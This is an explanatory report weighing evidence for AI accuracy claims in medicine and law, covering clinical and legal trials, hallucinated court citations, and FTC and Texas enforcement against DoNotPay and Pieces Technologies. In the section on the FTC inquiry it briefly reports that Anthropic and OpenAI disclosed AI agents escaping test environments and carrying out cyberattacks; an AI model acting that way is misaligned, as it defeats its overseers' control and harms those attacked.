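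The control group may also have learned from AI Consult. The trial started four days after the earlier study ended, and many of its control officers had probably already used the tool. In the earlier study, the share of visits that triggered a red warning at the first check fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool, which suggests they had learned to avoid some mistakes.

Independent Kenyan doctors did rate the notes more highly. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. But the trial found no difference in antibiotic use for fever, or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure or malnutrition. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the more favourable result in its headline and the main result in the line below.

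Officers often did not follow good advice, as with the kidney doctors. The panel considered 92% of 1,000 red warnings safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed only 19.5% of them in full. Some patients did benefit. One clinician, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) about a child she would have sent home had the tool not prompted her to look again. A specialist later confirmed the diagnosis. A 14-day count of treatment failures could easily miss such a benefit.

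A study in Nigeria helps explain how notes can improve while patients do no better. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), community health workers at two clinics wrote a plan for each patient, read a language model's feedback and then revised the plan. A doctor at the clinic saw the same patient separately and later judged both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. The study did not randomly assign patients to different care, and the doctor provided all the treatment.

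The health workers liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic doctors who read the notes afterwards preferred the revised plans. However, the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory results showed little or none either. After the feedback, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have been negative, but more such tests for anaemia and urinary infections. They did not find significantly more illness.

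The academic reviewers could also read the clinic doctor's notes, but they had not examined the patients. The model had only what the health worker wrote down. When the researchers gave it the symptoms the clinic doctor had noted, its feedback improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctor's. The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and those on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move the plan away from the clinic doctor's as towards it. The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the helpful ones. Agreement with one doctor is an imperfect standard, as the Watson studies showed, but the laboratory tests do not depend on opinion. The Nigerian result is a good reason to doubt that the full 13% and 16% in Kenya reflect better care,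 although the product, staff and patients were all different.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The most favourable large trial tested software that reads mammograms. In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read each scan. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues randomly assigned 105,934 women to this method or to one supported by AI (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, 2026). The software determined whether one or two radiologists should read each scan and helped them spot suspicious areas. Swedish cancer charities and public bodies paid for the trial.

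Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the higher detection rate did not bring more false alarms. Sánchez reports that the reading workload fell by 44%, which would help a health service short of radiologists even if detection had stayed the same.

The main outcome was *interval cancers*, which are found between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 women compared with 93. This is 12% lower, but the true effect could range from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers set out to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and they succeeded. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) reported that the AI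 group "achieved a 12% reduction", which is a stronger claim than the trial supports.

The rise in sensitivity also needs some care. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

- with AI, 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%;
- without AI, 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) = 74.0%, close to the published 73.8%.

AI led to 1.4 more cancers being found per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared later. So most of the extra cancers probably would not have been found within two years without AI. Finding them early may save lives, or some of them might never have caused harm. The trial has not measured deaths or unnecessary diagnoses, so its results don't show which is the case.

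Mammography may suit AI better than a conversation does because the software receives the whole image, and nobody has to decide which symptoms to mention. Sánchez describes a similar success in a colonoscopy trial. Software that marks possible growths on the screen raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. Most of the additional growths were small, and that trial did not measure cancer or deaths either.

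### Law students with newer tools

Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) ran the first randomised trial of AI in legal work, reported in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. They gave some law students GPT-4 for realistic legal tasks and graded the results without knowing who had used it. The students with GPT-4 finished much faster, but their work was only slightly and inconsistently better.

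In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with two newer kinds of tool. One was o1-preview, an early OpenAI *reasoning model*, which works through a problem in steps before answering. The other was Vincent AI, a legal product that uses retrieval-augmented generation. According to Law Quadrangle (2025), 127 students from two American law schools each completed six tasks, such as emailing a client or drafting a contract. Each student did two tasks with o1-preview, two with Vincent AI and two without AI. Because each student worked under all three conditions, a few strong students could not skew the result, but only about 42 students did each task under each condition.

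LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) reports that o1-preview and Vincent AI both significantly improved the quality of students' work and made the students more efficient. Students using o1-preview handed in work with some hallucinations, while those using Vincent AI had about as few as students without AI.

This is good evidence for retrieval. It need not conflict with the hallucination rates in the Stanford study, because the Stanford team scored the tools' unedited output, while the students could check and correct an answer before they handed it in, as a careful lawyer would.

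One of the researchers argued in Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* that what matters is "whether lawyers using AI outperform comparable lawyers who do not". That is a better question than how AI products compare with lawyers working without them, which Vals AI tested. However, a trial with students only partly answers it. In the GPT-4 trial, the weakest students gained most on the tasks where AI helped, so experienced lawyers might gain less.

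A newer trial of about 100 students also looked at what they learned. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that AI improved overall performance by nearly 60%, and that students who used it early on understood the legal principles at least as well afterwards. The 60% figure depends on the marking scale, because a rise from 5 to 8 out of 10 counts as 60% however much better the work is. The finding on learning is encouraging, but a single short trial cannot rule out a loss of skill over years of use. In one colonoscopy study that Sánchez cites, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before AI became routine and 22.4% afterwards. That study compared two periods rather than randomised groups, so something other than AI may have caused the drop.

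### How long a trial's result lasts

The trials that measure what happens to patients tend to take longest, and companies replace their models in the meantime.

| Trial | Main outcome | Software | Enrolment | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | Answers to written scenarios | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | August to October 2024 | February 2026 |
| Korom and colleagues | Doctors' ratings of records | GPT-4o | January to April 2025 | July 2025 |
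| Agweyu and colleagues | Treatment failure within 14 days | GPT-4o | April to July 2025 | Summer 2026 |
| Gommers and colleagues | Cancers between screenings | Mammography software | April 2021 to December 2022 | January 2026 |

The language models in the table were all out of date by the time the trials in *Nature Medicine* and *The Lancet* appeared. Agweyu and colleagues call their result a "temporal benchmark" for this reason. A company can fairly say that a newer model might do better, but it has no trial result for that model until somebody tests it in a trial.

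Some of these findings should still apply to newer models. In the Oxford trial, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had all the facts, so greater medical knowledge could have added at most five points. The remaining losses came from what users left out and what they did with the models' suggestions. A newer chatbot may reduce these losses by asking better questions, but whether that is enough depends on how people reply, which medical exams don't measure.

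## Observation of tools in clinics and court filings

Researchers can watch an AI product in ordinary use or read the records it leaves behind, such as court decisions. This evidence reveals problems that may not have occurred to the designers of a trial, who choose the participants, task and measurements in advance. Examples include dark photographs, a slow internet connection, and a lawyer who files a chatbot's answer without reading it.

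Field observation usually can't provide an error rate. A rate requires the number of uses as well as the number of failures, and people rarely record the uses that went well.

### Google's eye screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the back of the eye that can blind people with diabetes if nobody catches it early. Thailand aims to screen 60% of its diabetic patients each year but has only about 200 retinal specialists for around 4.5 million patients, according to Fudzilla. Nurses photograph patients' eyes, make a first assessment and send the pictures to an ophthalmologist. Google built software to grade the pictures on the spot.

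*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) had tested the software on 25,326 stored photographs from Thailand's screening programme, with a panel of international specialists setting the correct answers. For disease serious enough to refer, the software had a sensitivity of 97%, against 74% for the programme's human graders, and a specificity of 96%, against 98%. But the test included only photographs clear enough to grade.

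For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used Google's software. The software rejected more than a fifth of the photographs. Google had set a high standard for image quality as a precaution, and the nurses were working quickly, often in rooms too bright for a good picture. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist, often at another clinic on another day. Slow internet connections also held up the queue, because the clinics had to upload each picture for grading.

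Refusing a bad photograph is safer than guessing from it, but the patient still needs a result. Suppose 100 people have disease that needs a referral, and the software refuses the photographs of 20 of them. At 97% sensitivity, it would flag about 78 of the other 80. If all 20 refused patients saw a specialist, the programme would find about 98 of the 100 cases. If only half went, it would find about 88. The 2019 test could not have measured this difference because it excluded the bad photographs that cause it.

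Beede and colleagues did not measure the software's accuracy, but Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) did in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, which followed patients as Thai primary care clinics screened them. The software detected sight-threatening disease with a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%. Retinal specialists who read the same patients' photographs reached 84.8% and 95.5%. The software's 91.4% sensitivity is lower than the 97% from 2019, but it is for a more severe grade of disease, so the difference doesn't show that accuracy fell in the clinic.

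These results are compatible with what Beede and colleagues saw. The software graded well when it had a usable image, but the clinics had trouble supplying one. Raumviboonsuk and colleagues also concluded that any large programme has to account for clinics' surroundings and working routines.

Their study could measure error rates because it followed a defined group of patients and checked the software's grades whether or not anyone had complained. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes a similar approach in England, where an independent evaluation covered 20,258 consecutive screening episodes. The evaluation found that software could replace the first human grader if people reviewed every positive result and a random 10% of the negative ones. Checking a sample of the negatives can reveal missed cases, which would otherwise be indistinguishable from healthy patients.

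### From one case to more than 2,300

Courts keep no such sample, but they have a growing record of failures. These began to attract attention with *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case against an airline. Two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six decisions invented by ChatGPT. When the court questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

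The main public count is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database that the French legal researcher Damien Charlotin started in April 2025. It lists decisions worldwide in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. It had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 23 November it had 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

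Vaquill (2026), a legal data vendor, gives the most detailed breakdown by who filed. It downloaded the database on 12 October 2026 and counted 1,492 American cases. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) gives figures for a separate British collection, which also includes suspected and disputed cases.

| Who filed | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| People representing themselves | 885 (59%) | 64% |
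| Lawyers | 587 (39%) | 18% |
| Others, mixed or unclear | about 20 (1%) | 18% |
| Total | 1,492 | 100 |

Lee warns that his percentages do not compare the error rates of lawyers and people without lawyers. People without lawyers may simply file more AI-written documents, so the percentages do not show that they are more careless with AI. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that, worldwide, most cases involve people representing themselves and more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

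The database seems reasonably reliable as a list of cases. Stanford CIS (2025), a research centre at Stanford Law School, reviewed the court orders behind 117 American entries and removed only three, two because no lawyer was involved and one because it was a duplicate. But an entry does not always mean that someone was punished. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, and some of the others record only a warning.

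Besides invented cases, court filings also contain real authorities cited for things they do not support. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, reports that 933 of the 2,203 matters listed on 19 October (42%) involved this kind of error. Demir's experiment suggests one way it can happen. He gave six language models a passage from a court opinion and a list of possible rulings, with the option to answer "none of these". When he removed the correct ruling from the list, the models picked a wrong one 38% to 86% of the time.

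### Decisions that name a specialist tool

A lawyer's claim that Westlaw or LexisNexis produced a false citation is often weaker evidence against the vendors' promises than it seems. The court usually needs to decide only whether the lawyer checked the work, so it has no reason to work out which program made the mistake.

In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), an insurance dispute, retired judge Michael Wilner was handling a disagreement over documents for the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California. He found that about nine of the 27 citations in the plaintiff's ten-page brief were wrong in some way. At least two of the cases did not exist, and several quotations were false. The brief had persuaded him, or at least intrigued him, and he discovered the problem only when he looked up the cases. After he asked about two of them, the lawyers sent a corrected version that still contained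 about half a dozen other errors.

Wilner blamed "AI tools" without naming them. Trent Copeland, the lawyer who had prepared an outline for the brief, said in a sworn statement that he had used CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google's Gemini. He said he could not tell whether one of them had made the errors or he had copied something down wrongly. Invented cases are perhaps more likely to have come from Gemini, a general chatbot, than from the two legal products, but nothing in the order confirms this.

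The nine errors in 27 citations are not an error rate for any tool. Copeland said his colleagues had added most of the citations themselves, and a lawyer at the second firm swore that the firm used no AI in its work on the brief. Some of the nine errors may also have been slips such as a wrong page number. Wilner struck the briefs and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100.

*United States v. Farris*, which a federal appeals court decided on 3 April 2026, is stronger evidence. According to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), a lawyer's staff prepared a brief with CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. The brief cited real cases, but the court found false quotations and misleading arguments in it and linked them to the lawyer's failure to verify the AI's output. Vaquill quotes the court as saying that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology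 providers".

| Case | What the court found | What the lawyer said about the tools |
|---|---|---|
| *Lacey*, May 2025 | Invented cases and false quotations from unspecified AI tools | CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Gemini; unsure whether a tool or a copying mistake was to blame |
| *Fletcher v. Experian*, February 2026 | Hallucinated material, with no finding on which tool produced it | Casetext and vLex were among the sources |
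| *Farris*, April 2026 | Real cases with false quotations, after nobody properly checked AI output | CoCounsel |

*Farris* matters because only one tool was named, and it was newer than those in the Stanford study. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites the case alongside that study as evidence that retrieval-based tools hallucinate. The case is reasonable evidence that they still can, but not of how often they do. According to Demir, the person who wrote several filings in another recent case, *Mercante v. Tarzia*, admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Social Science Space reports that LexisNexis's AI is also among the tools named in the database.

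A lawyer's account of which tool produced an error may also be unreliable, because relying on an expensive legal database sounds more responsible than relying on a free chatbot. In *Fletcher*, the court fined the lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming.

Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. About 57 of these mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40, between a quarter and a third, named a product sold to lawyers. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) states that the lawyers who get caught used general chatbots "instead of tools built for legal work". Clio sells such tools, including Vincent, and the count does not support its claim. But the count also can't show which kind of product is more reliable without data on how much lawyers use each.

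### The missing denominator

The number of bad filings in the database is the product of the number of filings people prepare with AI, the share of those that contain a false citation, and the share of false citations that a court notices and writes about. The three factors are not known separately.

American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, nearly fifteen times as many. If courts noticed the same share of errors in both years, the rate could still have gone either way:

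| Growth in lawyers' AI-assisted filings | Bad filings per AI-assisted filing |
|---|---|
| 5 times as many | About 3 times as high |
| 15 times as many | About the same |
| 30 times as many | About half as high |

Nobody has measured that growth. Hicks cites a Law360 survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said in 2026 that they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. But someone who used it once a month in 2025 and every day in 2026 would count as one user both times. Courts also probably noticed a growing share of errors, because judges and opposing lawyers had become more suspicious. Charlotin began collecting cases only in April 2025, so he may have missed more of the earlier ones.

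The quarterly count has since started to fall. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline. He also told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered, even though he has developed a citation checker.

If lawyers and the public used AI 20% more in the third quarter than in the first, the 19% fall in the count of detected errors would mean that the rate per AI-assisted filing fell by about a third. That would be good news, but there are two reasons to be careful about it.

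Decisions reach the database late. In May it listed 1,455. By late November it contained roughly 1,630 from before that May date, assuming the second quarter's decisions were spread evenly, so about 175 were added after the May count. The counts for the latest quarters will probably grow too, which would make the decline smaller.

The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. A judge can find out in a minute that a case does not exist, but has to read a real one to see that a brief misdescribes it. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, quotes a federal appeals court as saying in February that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes". Suppose courts noticed half of all bad filings in the first quarter and 40% in the third. The actual number of bad filings would then have risen slightly, from 924 to 940, while the recorded count fell. Some errors would hardly ever reach the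 database. Hicks describes a test in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client did not need to give up, and a judge has little reason to object to that.

Clio estimated the rate of AI hallucinations in court cases by dividing about 955 American cases with a documented hallucination by the roughly 40 million court cases filed since January 2023, and got about one in 41,000. As Clio acknowledges, the 40 million include cases in which nobody used AI, and the 955 include only the errors that somebody caught. Nobody has good figures for how many cases involved AI or what share of errors were caught, but invented percentages show how much the rate could change. If people used AI in 5% of the cases, the rate among those cases would be about one in 2,100. If courts also caught only a tenth of the errors, it would be about one in 210.

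In controlled tests, researchers can count every citation, good or bad. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share that was invented or mismatched was about 25% for early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o from 2024, and 6.57% for GPT-5.1 from late 2025. If errors are independent, a brief with ten citations would have about a 12% chance of containing at least one bad citation at the GPT-4o rate and a 49% chance at the GPT-5.1 rate. These results count against the idea that newer models always invent less. They don't disprove Charlotin's explanation for the fall during 2026, because the test included no models released after 2025, and they don't show how many bad citations people removed before filing.

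Researchers have come closer to measuring how often hallucinated citations occur in science. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, whether or not anyone had complained about them, and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 alone were hallucinated. Preprint moderation and journals' own checks had caught only a fraction of them. A similar audit of court filings would need a comparison with older briefs, because lawyers made mistakes before they had AI. Liu and colleagues' citation checker found several errors in briefs submitted to state supreme courts before language models were available.

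## Regulators' investigations of accuracy claims

Outside researchers can test a product, but they usually can't find out how its maker arrived at an advertised accuracy figure. A regulator can order the company to hand over its test records. In the United States, whether an advertisement is lawful can depend on what evidence the company had when the advertisement ran, so regulators have a particular reason to ask for those records.

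### Evidence before the claim

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. The ban requires a company to have evidence for a factual claim, which lawyers call *substantiation*, before advertising it. A company that advertises its software as equal to a lawyer without checking breaks this rule, even if the software later proves to be that good.

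Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG's Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024) summarises 2023 FTC guidance, which warned that a claim about an AI product could be deceptive if it lacked scientific support or held only for certain users or conditions. Even a correctly calculated figure could be deceptive if it held only under certain conditions. Watson for Oncology's 93% figure, for example, left out four types of breast cancer.

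The rule makes a regulator's job easier than a researcher's in one respect. The Stanford team had to write 202 questions and score the responses by hand to show that legal research tools hallucinated. A regulator can ask the company for its own tests, and if the company has none, the regulator has a case without running the product.

However, the rule requires companies to have evidence, not to publish it. The Stanford team found no clear evidence for the legal vendors' promises, but the vendors may have had some in their files, which only someone with the power to demand documents could check.

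### DoNotPay's "robot lawyer"

DoNotPay sold an online subscription for help with legal problems such as parking tickets, small claims and contracts. It advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", which it said could "fight corporations, beat bureaucracy and sue anyone at the press of a button". According to the FTC's *DoNotPay, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), the company also claimed that one feature would check a small business's website for breaches of federal and state law, given only an email address, and could save the owner hundreds of thousands of dollars in legal fees.

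DoNotPay's website also credited the *Los Angeles Times* with saying that what the robot lawyer could do was "astonishingly similar" to what human lawyers do. The quote came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a blog the newspaper hosts for young people.

In its complaint, announced in September 2024, the FTC alleged that DoNotPay had not tested whether its service performed at the level of a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check the quality and accuracy of its legal features. A customer or researcher who tried the service might have noticed a bad contract, but could not have known whether the company had done these checks.

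DoNotPay settled without admitting the allegations, and the FTC's analysis gives no error rate for the documents. Because the company had not tested the product, it had no basis for saying the product was as good as a lawyer, which is enough to break the rule. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, called the legal advice "wholly inadequate" in a separate statement, but a failure to test a product does not prove that it is bad.

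The FTC approved the final order in January 2025 by five votes to none. DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and notify everyone who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The order also bars the company from advertising, without evidence, that its service performs like a lawyer or any other professional. Most of the order lasts 20 years.

The evidence must be "sufficient in quality and quantity" by the standards of the relevant field. For a claim that a product performs as well as lawyers, that would presumably mean a test like Vals AI's blind comparison of lawyers and AI products.

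Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to go further. The Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted clear disclaimers about possible errors, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy wanted audits before release and throughout the product's life. The FTC (2025) declined both requests, replying that the ban on misleading and unsupported claims was sufficient. The ban is a defensible remedy for false advertising, since a company that doesn't want to test its product can stop making claims about it. But it gave customers no accuracy figure and does not require DoNotPay to publish one.

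### Pieces Technologies and one error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, sells hospitals software that summarises patients' condition and treatment for doctors and nurses. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. The Texas attorney general announced a settlement with the company in September 2024. In the press release, he called its accuracy figures "likely inaccurate" and said that at least four major Texas hospitals had been giving the company patient data (Texas Attorney General, 2024).

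Pieces denied any wrongdoing. The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm* quotes the company as saying that it "believes strongly that it has accurately set forth its hallucination rate". The attorney general's announcement did not give the error rate investigators thought was correct, and the company's reply did not give the number of summaries checked. Neither statement shows who was right, but it is possible to calculate how much checking the claim would have needed.

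If a share *p* of all summaries contain a severe error, the chance of finding none in *n* summaries chosen at random is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is small, this is close to e^(−*pn*), which drops to about 5% when *pn* reaches 3. So if a checker finds no severe errors, any rate above 3/*n* is hard to believe, because at that rate the check would have found at least one severe error more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper limit.

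To bring that limit down to 1 in 100,000, somebody must check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error. If one turns up, they must check about 470,000 in total.

| Severe error rate to rule out | Checks needed if none has a severe error | Checks needed if one does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million |

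At five minutes each, 300,000 checks would take one doctor 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years at 2,000 hours a year. Five minutes is probably too short, since the doctor has to compare each summary with the patient's record. Even after all this work, a company might not be able to support its claim, because if its true rate of severe errors were 1 in 200,000, half the advertised limit, it would have only about a 22% chance of finding none.

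The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful here. Pieces Technologies (2023) reported that its first million summaries covered about 72,000 patients, or roughly 14 summaries each. If the software misreads a patient's allergy in one summary, it may well repeat the mistake in the next, so 300,000 summaries from about 22,000 patients would provide less evidence than 300,000 from different patients.

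Counting the severe errors that hospital staff report would be much cheaper, but it would treat every unnoticed error as a correct summary. If staff reported one severe error in ten, a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would look like 1 in 100,000.

Research on another AI tool, MedAgentBrief, gives an idea of what checking usually involves. Doctors at Stanford gave detailed feedback on 100 hospital discharge summaries it had drafted. Stanford University (2026) reports hallucinations in 2% of them, inaccuracies in 20% and omissions in 25%. According to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), the doctors judged none of the 100 likely to cause severe harm. This is a good result, but a sample of 100 can't rule out a rate as high as 3%, which is 3,000 times the rate Pieces advertised.

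The Stanford doctors also disagreed about how serious an error was. One rated a summary as likely to cause moderate harm because it left out a completed course of antibiotics, while independent reviewers decided it posed no risk. One such disagreement changes little in a study of 100 summaries, but a disagreement over a single severe error could decide whether 300,000 checks were enough to support a claimed rate of less than 1 in 100,000.

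### How the advertised rate changed

Pieces had earlier advertised a figure 100 times higher. In August 2023 it announced a severe hallucination rate of less than 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000, and said it guaranteed its low rate by contract. By September 2024 the software had written more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. A rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about 5,400 severe errors among them, while 1 in 100,000 would mean about 54.

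The software's error rate may really have fallen a hundredfold. The chief executive of Pieces said in 2023 that the rate was "improving rapidly" and on track to fall below one in a million. The drop may also come from a mistake in the units. The 2023 announcement also gave the rate as "<.001", or 0.1%, and the later advertising gave it as "<.001%". Adding a percent sign to the first figure would produce exactly this drop. This is only a guess, and Pieces evidently meant the lower figure by the time of the advertising, since it also wrote the rate as "<1 per 100,000".

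### What Pieces agreed to disclose

The settlement's terms would help a hospital distinguish between these explanations. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) explains that for five years, whenever Pieces advertises a measurement of its AI's output, the company must either say what the measurement means and how it was calculated or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. Pieces must also tell customers what kinds of data and models it used to train its products, what the products are for, and what limits and risks it knows about.

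The definition of "severe" matters as much as the calculation. Pieces pointed out that the industry has no common system for classifying hallucinations in hospital summaries, and said it had spent several years building one. That fairly answers any suggestion that it ignored an accepted standard, but without such a standard, a hospital cannot know what "severe" leaves out unless the company explains it. A wrong dose that a pharmacist would probably catch might count as severe under one system and not under another.

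*AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (Legal Newsline, 2024) reports that Pieces also accused the attorney general of misrepresenting the agreement, which the company said "makes no mention of the safety" of its products. That claim seems too strong, because WilmerHale's summary of the agreement includes a duty to disclose risks to patients, such as physical injury from inaccurate output. The company had a better case when it objected to the statement that it had put the public interest at risk, because the attorney general's announcement did not describe any patient harmed by the company's summaries.

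### Weak penalties and late action

Neither settlement produced a test of the product. The FTC's case against DoNotPay was largely about a lack of testing, and Pieces settled the Texas case by promising to explain its future accuracy figures. In 2024, hospitals could learn from the Texas case that the attorney general doubted Pieces' stated error rate, but not how often its summaries were wrong.

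The penalties were also small. Texas law allows up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024), but Pieces paid nothing. The company had announced $25 million in new financing about a week before the settlement. If doctors' time costs $100 an hour, the 25,000 hours of checking would cost $2.5 million, about 13 times what DoNotPay paid. A company that considered only the penalties might conclude that testing was not worth the money.

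A more modest claim is cheaper to support than an advertised error rate so low that almost nobody could verify it. Checking 3,000 summaries without finding a severe error would be enough to support Pieces' 2023 figure, and would cost about $25,000 at the same cost per summary.

A company can also avoid the duty to explain its figures by not giving any. The Texas agreement still bars Pieces from misleading customers about accuracy, but a phrase such as "highly accurate" is harder to disprove than a number. Thomson Reuters's "Fiduciary-Grade AI" is similarly vague. Regulators who pursue only precise claims may encourage companies to make vague ones.

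Both cases came after customers had relied on the products. DoNotPay's order became final at least a year after the subscriptions it covers began, and about four years after for some customers. Pieces had been selling its summaries to hospitals for about 20 months when it settled with Texas. A refund or notice can help someone who paid for a useless subscription, but can't undo a missed court deadline or a treatment decision based on a false summary.

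### The inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Google's parent company, OpenAI, Meta and four other chatbot makers to explain how they measure, test and monitor their products, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025). The orders were part of a market study focused on children and teenagers. The agency usually publishes a report after such a study, but Claims Journal (2025) notes that this can take years, by which time the companies will probably have replaced the chatbots.

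A separate inquiry, which could lead to enforcement, began in summer 2026. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported on 30 September that the FTC had confirmed it was investigating possible risks to consumers. Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and carried out cyberattacks.

On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena. A spokesperson confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the demands concerned potential consumer protection violations, but declined to say more. Citing an unnamed source, Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each demand was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents,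 safeguards, privacy policies and marketing.

Twelve days later the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, adds that people at other AI companies had received such demands too, though the agency did not name them. Anthropic told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design, and that it would probably continue to face more government scrutiny than its competitors.

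The FTC has not said that it is examining accuracy claims in medicine or law, and it has not accused either company of breaking the law. The request for marketing materials suggests that it may compare the companies' public statements with their own records. That could include accuracy claims, but the known focus is safety. A lawsuit that a group of states filed against OpenAI on 14 October also focuses on safety. It alleges that the company misled users, including children, about how safe its chatbot was.

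Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, wrote in his DoNotPay statement that Congress had not given the agency power "to regulate AI standing alone". On that view, the FTC can act when a company deceives customers about its AI or treats them unfairly, but it cannot set a minimum accuracy for medical or legal products. A developer that advertised a high error rate would have met its duty to be truthful, and hospitals and law firms would have to decide whether the product was good enough.

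## Which tests and disclosures would have exposed the gaps

Checks before sale could have caught most of the gaps described so far, and the companies could usually have run those checks themselves.

| Product | Headline claim | Check, and its result | Possible before sale? | Who could have run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watson for Oncology | 93% agreement with specialists | Count only green options, with no second look: 46% | Yes | IBM, or a cancer hospital |
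| Epic sepsis model, first version | AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 | Use another hospital's records: 0.63 | Yes | Epic, with a hospital that had supplied no data |
| GPT-4 on the bar exam | 90th percentile | Compare with July candidates: 68th | Yes | OpenAI, from a public chart |
| OpenEvidence | 100% on exam questions | Draw 500 questions at random from a public set: 89.6% | Yes | The company, or anyone with access |
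| Lexis+ AI | "Hallucination-free" linked citations | Read the cited sources: 17% of answers false or badly sourced | Yes | LexisNexis, or anyone with access |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Hallucinations cut "to nearly zero" | The same: 33% | Yes | Thomson Reuters, or anyone with access |
| DoNotPay | Works like a human lawyer | Have lawyers grade its documents: no result | Yes | DoNotPay |
| Google's eye screening | 97% sensitivity | Count the photographs it refuses in clinics: over a fifth | Only in a pilot | Google, with Thai clinics |
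| AI Consult at Penda | 16% fewer diagnostic errors | Follow patients for 14 days: no clear benefit | No | Penda, with outside researchers |
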